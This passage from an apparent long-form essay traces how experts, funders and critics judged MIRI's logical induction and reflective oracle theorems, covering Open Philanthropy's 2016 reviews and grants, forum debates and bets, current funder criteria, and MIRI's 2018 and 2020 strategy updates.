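This freedom makes it harder to call the definition deep, because mathematicians often consider an object deep when different approaches to a problem lead to it. Wyeth and colleagues leave open how central or unique reflective oracles are among solutions to the grain of truth problem, and the Google team has since built an alternative for part of the same work. AI theorists are asking these questions, and there is little sign that specialists in computability have joined them.

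Game theorists would be the natural judges of the grain of truth result, since economists posed the problem. But the solution appeared at an AI conference, and the researchers who later corrected and extended it also work on AI. This may reflect where the researchers chose to publish more than what economists would think of the result. Economists may also be wary of assuming that all players consult the same oracle.

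Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief with mathematical tools, have given logical induction a mixed reception. TARK accepted it, and Corfield engaged with it within a day of Yuan's post, but Mercier and colleagues did not cite it in 2026 when they asked how a computable probability function could learn logically. In the 2016 forum thread, an academic from outside decision theory and AI reported that respect for MIRI's work was steadily rising in universities. Even if true, this concerned MIRI as a whole and doesn't show what anyone thought of these two theorems.

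### When hard proofs become cheap

Difficulty used to be indirect evidence of importance, because a hard proof took a skilled person years, and skilled people try not to waste that much time. Suppose mathematicians would do that much work on 30% of important questions but only 3% of unimportant ones. Seeing such a proof should then multiply your odds that the question is important by ten. If an AI system attempts every question and succeeds equally often with both kinds, its proof shouldn't change your odds.

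The Logic, a news site, reported that AI was making or assisting with breakthroughs on major open problems in mathematics in 2026. One was an OpenAI model's discovery in geometry, announced in May. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year and had tried to solve the problem himself, called it "a really impressive piece of work". His praise is excellent evidence that the problem was hard, but not that the answer helps with anything outside mathematics. After winning the medal, Tsimerman took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

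Levine thinks mathematicians who want to help society cope with AI should ask "of all the theorems we might prove, which ones deserve the effort?" He also thinks definitions matter in practice, since engineers will use them to describe what they build. A better proof won't fix a definition of safe behaviour that leaves out something important.

Soares made a related argument in 2016, after reviewers for Open Philanthropy had been unimpressed by two MIRI papers that led up to logical induction. He agreed that the results were easy to prove once somebody was looking for them, and said that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive step was Garrabrant's discovery of the conflict that logical induction later resolved. Soares was defending his own organisation, and he admitted that the difficulty of an insight is much harder to judge afterwards than the difficulty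 of a proof. But his distinction matters more now that AI can often find the proof.

Posing questions is also starting to take less human effort. Levine reports that one night in July 2026, while he slept, an AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems in AI safety. He had a second model check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant, and the problems that passed became the first entries in a public collection. So a precise new question no longer shows that a person thought it worth asking. If someone adopts the question or definition for a problem of their own, that is stronger evidence of its value. Oesterheld and colleagues did this with the idea behind the logical induction criterion, and the Google team did it with reflective oracles.

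The two theorems themselves were proved when proofs still took a lot of work, so the effort put into them did show that people thought they mattered. But most of those people worked at MIRI or with it, and were already known to value the research.

A machine-checked proof is also weaker evidence of mathematicians' interest than it used to be. *Math for AI safety* describes an automated pipeline that writes formal proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. If a similar system formalised logical induction, it would remove any remaining doubt about the proof, but it would not show that any mathematician found the theorem useful.

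## How Open Philanthropy weighed the results

When Open Philanthropy was deciding in 2016 how much money to give MIRI, it had to judge whether the two theorems help make AI safe, which most of the experts who published or discussed them were not doing. It found MIRI's research unusually hard to evaluate, so it organised a review with separate questions about the quality of the results and their relevance to safety.

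### Five results and two sets of questions

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy lists them, and all five belong to HRAD:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which extends a theorem-proving program so that it can reason about proofs in its own logic.
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy.
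- "Inductive Coherence", about giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", about predicting the results of computations that may take a very long time.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the papers. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and in particular how it would make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

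Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, set out the questions in an email that Soares later published. He asked the outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited deductive power. He didn't ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much more results of the same kind would help with AI risk. This division was sensible because a computer scientist can judge whether a proof is new without having a view on AI safety. It also made sense to ask the advisers two separate questions, since an adviser may think that a result advances an agenda that isn't worth pursuing.

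Logical induction got much less scrutiny than the other four results. MIRI wanted to keep it confidential while Open Philanthropy was commissioning the outside reviews, so no outsider reviewed it. Instead, MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

Nobody reviewed reflective oracles. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would do valuable research. Older work also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on some of it, including the 2015 paper on reflective oracles.

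Soares named the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem among MIRI's top five results, but it was not on Open Philanthropy's list of five. Soares had counted "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays as one result, while Open Philanthropy counted them as two. He gave the grain of truth paper at least a 40% chance of a "good" rating from outside reviewers, higher than his forecast for any of the four papers they read. The 2016 review therefore provides no evidence about reflective oracles, and it may have left out the result most likely to impress outsiders.

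### What Soares expected and what the reviewers wrote

Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the reviews because he thought this would help Open Philanthropy interpret the answers. He also invited Soares to suggest a better test if the exercise seemed a waste of time, but Soares didn't suggest one in his published reply.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The table compares the outsiders' reviews with the forecasts.

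| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers | What the outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 10% good, 65% "meh", 25% bad | One reviewer, who called the results an important milestone |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% good, 60% "meh", 20% bad | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 8% good, 57% "meh", 35% bad | One found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought the paper added very little |

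The reviewers didn't use Soares's three labels, but it seems fair to read the rows as good, "meh" and bad. He had given those outcomes probabilities of 10%, 60% and 35%. Their product is about 2%, compared with about 4% for a baseline that gives every label a probability of one third. Soares did better than this baseline on the two papers about logical uncertainty, but worse overall because he underrated the paper on reflection.

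He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. One outside reviewer found several problems in its proofs, including in a lemma the main theorem needed, but suspected they were fixable. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

The outsiders' estimates of difficulty varied a lot. One thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results on delays and a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". For the paper on reflection, the reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

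The advisers were no more enthusiastic about relevance. Each compared a paper's promise with other approaches to safe AI. The highest rating in the four published reviews was "fairly typical", given to the paper on reflection. The adviser who read the paper on delays found logical uncertainty a very interesting topic but thought the results barely addressed it.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, unfavourable reviews are weak evidence about the quality of its research. Making this argument in advance helps MIRI's credibility, because at that point it could not have been an excuse for bad news. But the review of the paper on reflection counts against the argument, because it shows that at least some reviewers could recognise merit in MIRI's unusual research without a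 long conversation. The paper dealt with an obscure subject and barely discussed AI safety, yet its outside reviewer praised it and recommended supporting further work.

### How two unimpressive papers led to logical induction

"Inductive Coherence" describes an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements. If two statements are known to exclude each other, the algorithm gives them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even while it is still unknown whether either is true. One outside reviewer saw no reason to care about the particular properties the paper required. The other wanted natural examples in which this algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness.

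The paper on delays is about learning from statistical patterns when some answers arrive very late. An outside reviewer asked why it wouldn't be enough to average many forecasters and give more weight to those with better records, which is a standard method. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail.

In a simplified version of the problem, a learner must predict bits that come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each batch gets one toss of a fair coin, which sets every bit in it, and the learner sees the answers only when the batch is over. The right forecast for each new batch is 50%. But if the batch of 100 comes up heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads will have the best record so far, because that batch is nine times as long as the earlier ones put together. The standard method then gives heads a probability close to 100% for the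 next batch, and has a 50% chance of being wrong on all 1,000 bits.

The remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions spaced far enough apart that the answer to each arrives before the next question. Each coin toss then counts once, and the forecaster who always says 50% scores better in the long run.

Soares didn't find either paper compelling alone. He valued them for the conflict between their methods, which led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) made the same point when it announced the grant on 6 September, six days before it announced logical induction. It called the reviews "generally negative" and said it was more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. It acknowledged that its explanations might have been weak, or that the importance of the results might have been hard for anyone to see from the papers alone.

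The adviser who read "Inductive Coherence" was not optimistic about the paper but thought it "perhaps more interesting" that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile it with the one in the paper. The adviser could imagine this leading to something more exciting. The review form covered each paper separately, so it gave reviewers little reason to consider how two papers were related. A funder who wants to assess a line of research could ask directly what conflict or puzzle a set of results has exposed. This suggestion is close to Yudkowsky's view that most of the benefit comes from posing problems crisply.

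Several of the reviewers' objections also apply to logical induction, so this history doesn't show that the objections were wrong. One outside reviewer pointed out that a decision-maker in a hurry would have to act on an early estimate, and strongly suspected that no program could determine how close such an estimate was to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved that logical inductors have much the same limitation.

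The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" also argued that eventually recognising more patterns makes a reasoner stronger without necessarily making it safer. A system that misses a pattern may still be safe if it reports its uncertainty. The long-run standard also allows a system to assign high confidence to a mistaken claim it has not proved, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. Logical induction has the same gap, because its criterion also concerns only the long run. The adviser expected to learn more by studying a real system such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. If AlphaGo rates a position as winning, it should give the same rating to any position from which it can move there, and researchers could measure how its consistency improves with more search and training.

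Logical induction does answer the complaint that the required properties seemed arbitrary, because they all follow from its one criterion.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agent foundations agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

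Reviewers on the whole found the results "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exceptions were the paper on reflection and Kosoy's draft, and reviews of the draft were very mixed. Open Philanthropy summarised the advisers' view by comparing the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisers expected that a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

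This comparison measures the amount of work, not the value of any one result. It also provides little evidence about logical induction, which most of the advisers had not reviewed. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI thought the new result was more impressive than its older work, but said it would remain very uncertain about this until it could review a written version.

MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, with a strong chance of renewal the following year.

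Open Philanthropy made the grant partly for reasons that had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail. It expected the grant to bring more people and a wider range of approaches into the field, and it saw promise in MIRI's new machine learning agenda. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

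Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment, since few people were clearly qualified to judge this kind of research. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested he might understand the problem better than the others. He had also worked on such questions with MIRI, so his optimism may partly reflect a shared taste in problems.

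### Dewey's argument from few advocates

In his own 2017 assessment of HRAD, Dewey gave a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI systems in time. This estimate assumed that HRAD reached a high level of maturity and that people did relatively little other alignment research. He thought the second assumption was unrealistic, because researchers might instead train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. If that worked, HRAD would add little. Taking such alternatives into account, he lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the right figure for deciding what to fund.

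Besides doubting that HRAD would apply to real systems, he also considered how researchers had received it. If HRAD were very promising, he would have expected more AI researchers to strongly advocate for it. Good basic science should appeal to some outsiders even if its style is unfamiliar, and researchers who work on current systems should be interested in a theory that applies to those systems.

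Dewey gave three reasons to doubt that researchers had ignored good work because MIRI was outside the academic system and wrote in an unusual way. First, the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised some of them. People put off by MIRI's manner would probably have been more dismissive. Second, he had talked at length with the technical advisers and was fairly confident that they were responding to the research itself. Third, other topics that MIRI had promoted did attract outside researchers. For example, Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work, even though that topic was also associated with MIRI.

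Dewey recognized that good research could fail to win advocates in its field. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, yet few philosophers advocated it, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain HRAD's lack of advocates the same way, because his confidence in the decision theory came mainly from a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had done the same for HRAD.

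His argument applies to HRAD as a whole, so we can't infer from it how much he valued logical induction in particular. He also didn't think a 10% chance was a reason to stop funding the work. Other funders were likely to neglect HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference if HRAD turned out to matter. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

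### One very positive review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons. It had by then made more grants for AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher.

This researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these conditions and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. The lack of such an advocate had troubled Dewey.

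On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That chance may be enough to justify a grant from a funder willing to back long shots, even one that expects the research to fail.

The size of the grant is a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy thought of the theorem. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI conservatively estimated it could usefully spend. Open Philanthropy made this support conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. It usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so a higher opinion of logical induction might not have produced a larger grant.

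### How much one endorsement is worth

The value of a single enthusiastic review depends on how many people the funder asked. To see how much this can matter, suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that some research is valuable. Suppose also that a reviewer strongly endorses valuable research with probability 0.3 and other research with probability 0.1. If the funder asks one reviewer and gets an endorsement, the probability that the research is valuable rises to

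(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%.

Now suppose the funder asks ten reviewers and exactly one endorses the research. If their judgements are independent, the chance of this result is

10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.12 if the research is valuable,

10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 if it is not.

One endorsement in ten is about three times as likely for research without much value, so the funder's 10% should fall to about 3%.

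| What the funder knows | Probability that the research is valuable |
|---|---|
| It asked one reviewer, who endorsed the research | 25% |
| It asked five, and exactly one endorsed it | 11% |
| It asked ten, and exactly one endorsed it | 3% |
| It asked ten, and at least one endorsed it | 14% |

The last row describes someone who hears about an endorsement and knows there were ten reviewers, but doesn't know what the others thought. A donor who reads only the favourable review is in roughly this position, but may not know how many reviewers there were.

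Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can put real numbers into this calculation. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it asked about logical induction or how it found the one who was so positive. Dewey and Christiano both reviewed the result in 2016, but their reviews are not in the published collection. The lukewarm outside reviewers from that year can't be counted as the nine silent reviewers in the example, because they had read other papers.

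The chances of an endorsement are also guesses. A reviewer with an existing interest in AI safety may be easier to please. If such a reviewer would endorse valuable research half the time and other research a quarter of the time, a single endorsement would raise the probability that the research is valuable from 10% to only 18%. Reviewers with similar training also tend to agree with one another, so nine unimpressed reviewers from the same field are weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

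The review is unpublished, so it is hard to know whether the reviewer was endorsing the mathematics, its relevance to safety, or both. Open Philanthropy mentioned the review when discussing its earlier difficulty in judging the technical quality of MIRI's research.

### Later grants

The next grant is even harder to read as a judgement on either theorem. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended two more years of support for MIRI, and it added money that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the total as $2,652,500, an amount set by a committee, and says that the arguments for and against were much the same as before.

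According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019), a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from several organisations and discussed it. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the members' allocations. This method lets one enthusiastic member raise a grant considerably. If three members had proposed $1 million, $2 million and $6 million for an organisation, it would have received $3 million.

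Open Philanthropy adopted this method because it was very uncertain about the right amounts. It also warned that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. That warning applies to anyone who treats the growth in MIRI's funding as evidence that experts had come to value logical induction. In 2020, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $7,703,750, again for general support.

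### What funders of alignment theory ask for now

Funders have since said more explicitly what they want from theoretical work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. One group of these areas, "Trust from first principles", calls for principled ways to predict how AI systems will behave. In this group, Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund methods that use a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare for random testing to find. ARC's work on heuristic estimates has the same aim.

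Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, lists the detailed criteria on its website. Theoretical proposals on how neural networks learn and generalise must not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic conditions. Researchers should check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims, and they should have a feasible way to extend the work to systems like language models. Logical induction and reflective oracles would have had trouble meeting these conditions because they need far more computation than any real system has.

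Both theorems fit better under another heading, foundational research into agency and intelligence. Applicants there must have engaged deeply with earlier work and have a strong record in philosophically difficult fields. Coefficient Giving would also like them to connect their ideas with experiments where possible. It sets a high bar for these proposals because it thinks the topic's intellectual appeal has been "out of proportion to its tractability". It encourages applicants who have another option to choose that instead. It also admits that it may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, a difficulty Open Philanthropy had reported with MIRI nine years earlier.

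The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more open to theory. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists fields from the most theoretical to the most empirical, but it ties all of them to the practical questions of how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of its Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, of which about one in thirteen succeeded. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. They then helped 101 shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans and their account of how the research would lead to safer AI, before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the applications a final time. UK AISI's *The Alignment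 Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, likewise asks for a plausible argument that a successful project would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems. It also considers whether the proposal is technically sound and fits a published research agenda. A proposal to develop logical induction further would therefore need the argument that Open Philanthropy's advisers found missing or unconvincing in 2016.

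The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the technology investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, relies more on individual judgement. Tallinn and a group of recommenders give numerical estimates of how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the fund bases its recommendations on those estimates. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a network for researchers in agent foundations. For 2026, the fund planned to have six recommenders distribute between $10 million and $20 million in its main track.

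## How critics and MIRI itself judged the results

Donors who couldn't commission reviews had to judge MIRI's research from public evidence. In October 2016, some of them argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, about whether people outside MIRI had any good reason to be impressed by the research.

### Lewis's argument from outward signs

The critic, Gregory Lewis, who also posted as Thrasymachus, took two criticisms from Open Philanthropy's reviews: that MIRI's research probably wouldn't help much with AI risk, and that it was unimpressive as research. The second bothered him more. AI risk is an obscure subject, so he was glad to see people try different approaches, but he wanted them done well.

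Most donors can't judge the mathematics, so Lewis looked for things that usually accompany good research, such as publications, praise from academics, interest from companies and collaborations. He found the evidence for most of these "pretty thin on the ground". He welcomed the excitement about logical induction, but noted that the people blogging about it were former staff or already close to MIRI. An earlier MIRI idea about decision theory had caused similar excitement, but he thought it had then disappointed. He did not think any of this justified an organisation that spent $2 million a year.

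Lewis was half right that the bloggers had a connection to MIRI. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2016) pointed readers to two blogs, the n-Category Café and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's Shtetl-Optimized. Yuan, who wrote the n-Category Café post, had been an intern at MIRI. But Nate Soares replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, and Lewis apologised if he had overstated the connection.

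Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, also questioned the signs themselves. He argued that a non-profit can do research that doesn't suit companies' wish for profit or academics' need to publish, so it would make little sense for MIRI to recreate the pressure to publish. He thought logical induction, and plausibly reflective oracles, could be useful research and also lead to collaborations with academics.

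Soares attributed much of the poor review to the distance between MIRI and its reviewers. MIRI's researchers had thought about these problems for over a decade, had ruled out many obvious ideas, and deliberately chose topics that universities and companies would neglect. He was still surprised that Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, was so unconvinced, and partly blamed himself.

Lewis was more worried after this reply. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since two of the people involved had worked with MIRI and Dewey had spent over 100 hours on it. If even they had failed to understand the research, MIRI seemed to him "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought weak research was a much better explanation than a failure to understand it.

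Soares said that Dewey had written up his understanding halfway through the review, and that the write-up contained many misunderstandings. Their early talks had centred on questions like which failures to expect in an AI system whose programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer these questions, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research to prevent a specific failure. This makes logical induction harder to judge, because nobody can test it by looking for the failure it was supposed to prevent.

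Lewis had also asked why MIRI hadn't submitted the papers most likely to impress academics. Soares said that MIRI had produced only ten relevant papers between January 2015 and March 2016, and that if he had wanted to impress, he might have chosen the grain of truth paper and Critch's theorem on cooperating programs. Critch's theorem would have been an awkward choice in hindsight. A respected logic journal later published it with a gap in the proof, so Lewis's signs can also make MIRI's work look better than it is.

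### What the bets settled

Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. *Bet Payoff 1 OpenPhil MIRI Grant Increase* (2017) describes a similar bet he made in 2017 with a man named Ben. Lewis bet that for two years Open Philanthropy would neither report more confidence in MIRI nor give it a larger grant. He lost both bets, the one with Ben after four months, when Open Philanthropy announced its $3.75 million grant to MIRI. Shulman asked Lewis to send the winnings to MIRI, and Lewis conceded that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

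But the bets were about a funder's opinion, which had changed largely because of one unpublished review of logical induction. When a forum commenter named Dunja later asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated the work, Open Philanthropy answered that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Dunja objected that a panel should assess such a large grant. Lewis had some reason to think better of MIRI once a well-informed funder did, but he couldn't learn from the grant what was good about the theorem.

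Ben said he had trusted a different set of experts, those at MIRI, rather than simply backing his own judgement against the experts. He added that people who trust mathematics journals need reasons too. Another commenter answered that people can easily tell who has status in a field but find it very hard to tell who is bringing it closer to the truth. Lewis's method has this weakness, and so does Ben's unless he can say why MIRI's judgement deserved his trust.

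### Whether outsiders can assess what only insiders appreciate

Outsiders can slowly assess such a result by watching whether more people come to appreciate it. Soares expected appreciation to grow as MIRI got better at explaining itself. Suppose a donor thinks an idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and that supporters can persuade a careful outsider within a year for 60% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If they fail for a year, the probability that the idea is good drops to 33%. If the subject is so unfamiliar that the figures are 20% and 10%, it drops only to 47%. Unfamiliarity is therefore a fair excuse at first, but after five years of failure at those same yearly rates, the probability should be down to about 36%.

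Dewey's experience counts against MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he reported that Open Philanthropy had tried to write more detailed arguments for HRAD. The arguments didn't seem to capture MIRI's views well, and he didn't find them very understandable or persuasive.

Outsiders could assess the theorem more easily than the research agenda. Yuan explained logical induction in a blog post, and outsiders such as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh later restated the whole algorithm and criticised it in detail. Only the argument that logical induction would help make AI safe seemed to require an insider's knowledge.

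Lewis had also said that the problem behind his doubts would probably fix itself if logical induction took off as MIRI hoped. Ten years later it hasn't taken off in that way, although outsiders have borrowed its ideas.

### A donor who valued the framing of problems

A month after Lewis's criticism, Owen Cotton-Barratt reached the opposite decision in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016). He had talked with MIRI's researchers several times over about three years and knew some of them personally. He wasn't convinced that MIRI's agenda, or anyone else's, was what AI safety needed, and he wanted people to pursue several.

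He called Open Philanthropy's comparison of MIRI with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, and thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented of them. He also thought that much of the value lay in stating a problem in technical terms, after which the solution might not be hard. His example was the reflective oracles paper, which he noted Open Philanthropy hadn't reviewed. He was impressed that somebody had given classical game theory a theoretical foundation, and could see various ways this might be useful.

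Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, replied that the reviewers had also cared about framing. He quoted an outside reviewer who had asked why the properties in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones to study. Steinhardt argued that nobody can assess a definition separately from the theory people can build on it. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he had partly misread the review. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how to interpret unclear work. He was inclined to think that MIRI had useful theory and explained it badly, while the reviewers suspected that if MIRI couldn't explain the theory's value, there might not be much of it.

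Cotton-Barratt chose his example well by Steinhardt's standard, because other people have since built a good deal of theory on the definition of a reflective oracle. He picked the paper in 2016 by asking what problem it framed. Little of that theory existed then, so he could have learned almost nothing by counting citations or outside uses. This is only one success, however, and he didn't predict who would use the paper or for what.

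His other reasons for giving had less to do with theorems. Research that applied machine learning to AI safety was growing quickly and mainly needed people, whereas MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this made the case for MIRI 5 to 20 times stronger for a donor than for someone deciding where to work. MIRI's staff had also repeatedly failed to explain something to him, then succeeded more than a year later. He had once thought decision theory was fairly irrelevant to AI safety, but now saw how it could matter. He still counted a failure to explain an idea as mild evidence against it, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain.

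Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, explained such delays by describing four stages of research. It starts as a glimmer that one person can't put into words, then becomes an intuition shared by a few colleagues. Later, many people in the field find it interesting but disagree about its value, and finally everyone recognises its value. She thought no work in AI safety had reached the last stage, and that good research could take years to advance. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed, but thought MIRI made too little effort to explain its foundations. He said that researchers who try to explain an idea very clearly sometimes discover they don't understand it themselves. Logical induction is still at Salamon's third stage, where many people find it interesting but disagree about its value.

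### Markets without the logic

A commenter on the LessWrong forum admired logical induction but thought people were admiring the wrong part. The commenter saw its elegant core as a theory of "infinitary markets", which stay open forever and have shares that may take arbitrarily long to pay out and infinitely many participants who together use every computable strategy. In the commenter's view, logical sentences and proofs are an "arbitrary embellishment" that hides how much the market contributes.

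A non-mathematical example illustrates the critic's point. Suppose each share pays a dollar if a particular photograph shows a cat, and somebody slowly labels the photographs while the traders watch. The algorithm could set prices in the same way, using labels instead of proofs. If an efficient program could generate an endless list of photographs that all showed cats, the market would eventually price those shares near a dollar before the photographs were labeled. The provability induction theorem is the same result for provable sentences.

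Later uses of the algorithm support the critic. Kosoy replaced logical sentences with observations, and Oesterheld and colleagues replaced them with decisions. MIRI's own newsletter described the algorithm as assigning probabilities to empirical claims as well as mathematical ones. But some of the theorems need the logic. Arithmetic can describe programs, including the one that sets the market's prices, and those about a logical inductor's beliefs about itself could not be stated without this.

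The critic also objected that using sentences makes a price look like the probability that the sentence is true. The critic said the price is closer to the probability that the proof system will eventually confirm the sentence, or more precisely, that the sentence is true in a random model of the axioms. The last two descriptions differ when the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence. The proof system will never confirm that sentence or its negation, yet their prices settle at values that add up to a dollar, so the description in terms of models is the correct one.

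People usually care about what is true of the ordinary whole numbers, which form only one of those models. A logical inductor never rules out that certain programs that run forever will halt, because in some models they do halt, after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number.

This doesn't count against the theorem as an answer to its motivating problem, because a general tool can still solve a specific problem. Logical uncertainty concerns statements that logic already settles, and these have the same truth value in every model.

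The criticism does affect how to credit later work. Uses of the market idea to forecast observations or make decisions are evidence that the idea is fruitful, but they aren't further progress on logical uncertainty. Counting them all in favour of the logical theorem would give it too much credit.

### MIRI's own verdict in 2018

MIRI was already working on other approaches when it announced logical induction. *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016) lists the theorem among the year's biggest news, along with half the research team having started work on a machine learning agenda. Garrabrant still treated logical uncertainty as unfinished in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). He named it as a central example of the problems in one of MIRI's research areas, which studies how an agent can model a world that contains it.

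That November, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) listed logical induction and reflective oracles among MIRI's contributions to conceptual progress. Soares wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they reason about mathematics. He called this an interesting hint, though not a full answer, about how such reasoning works, and considered it relevant because AI systems might reason about mathematics in the same way. The evidence supports this claim, which is modest for MIRI's best-known theorem.

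Soares judged the theorems by whether they reduced confusion, which he considered the purpose of the research. He quoted Salamon, who said that without the idea of reducing confusion she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane". Her example was logical induction. MIRI had been very excited about it and had even worried about whether it was safe to publish, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

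The same update described research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers were writing software to test their intuitions and looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand than a neural network trained by gradient descent. The work had started from the ideas of three people, including Fallenstein, who had co-written the reflective oracles papers. Soares presented it as a new approach to the same problems, and said that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't like it either. So MIRI had changed its strategy without rejecting the theorems. But it now kept most new results private by default, which left outsiders even less to judge.

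### What failed in 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

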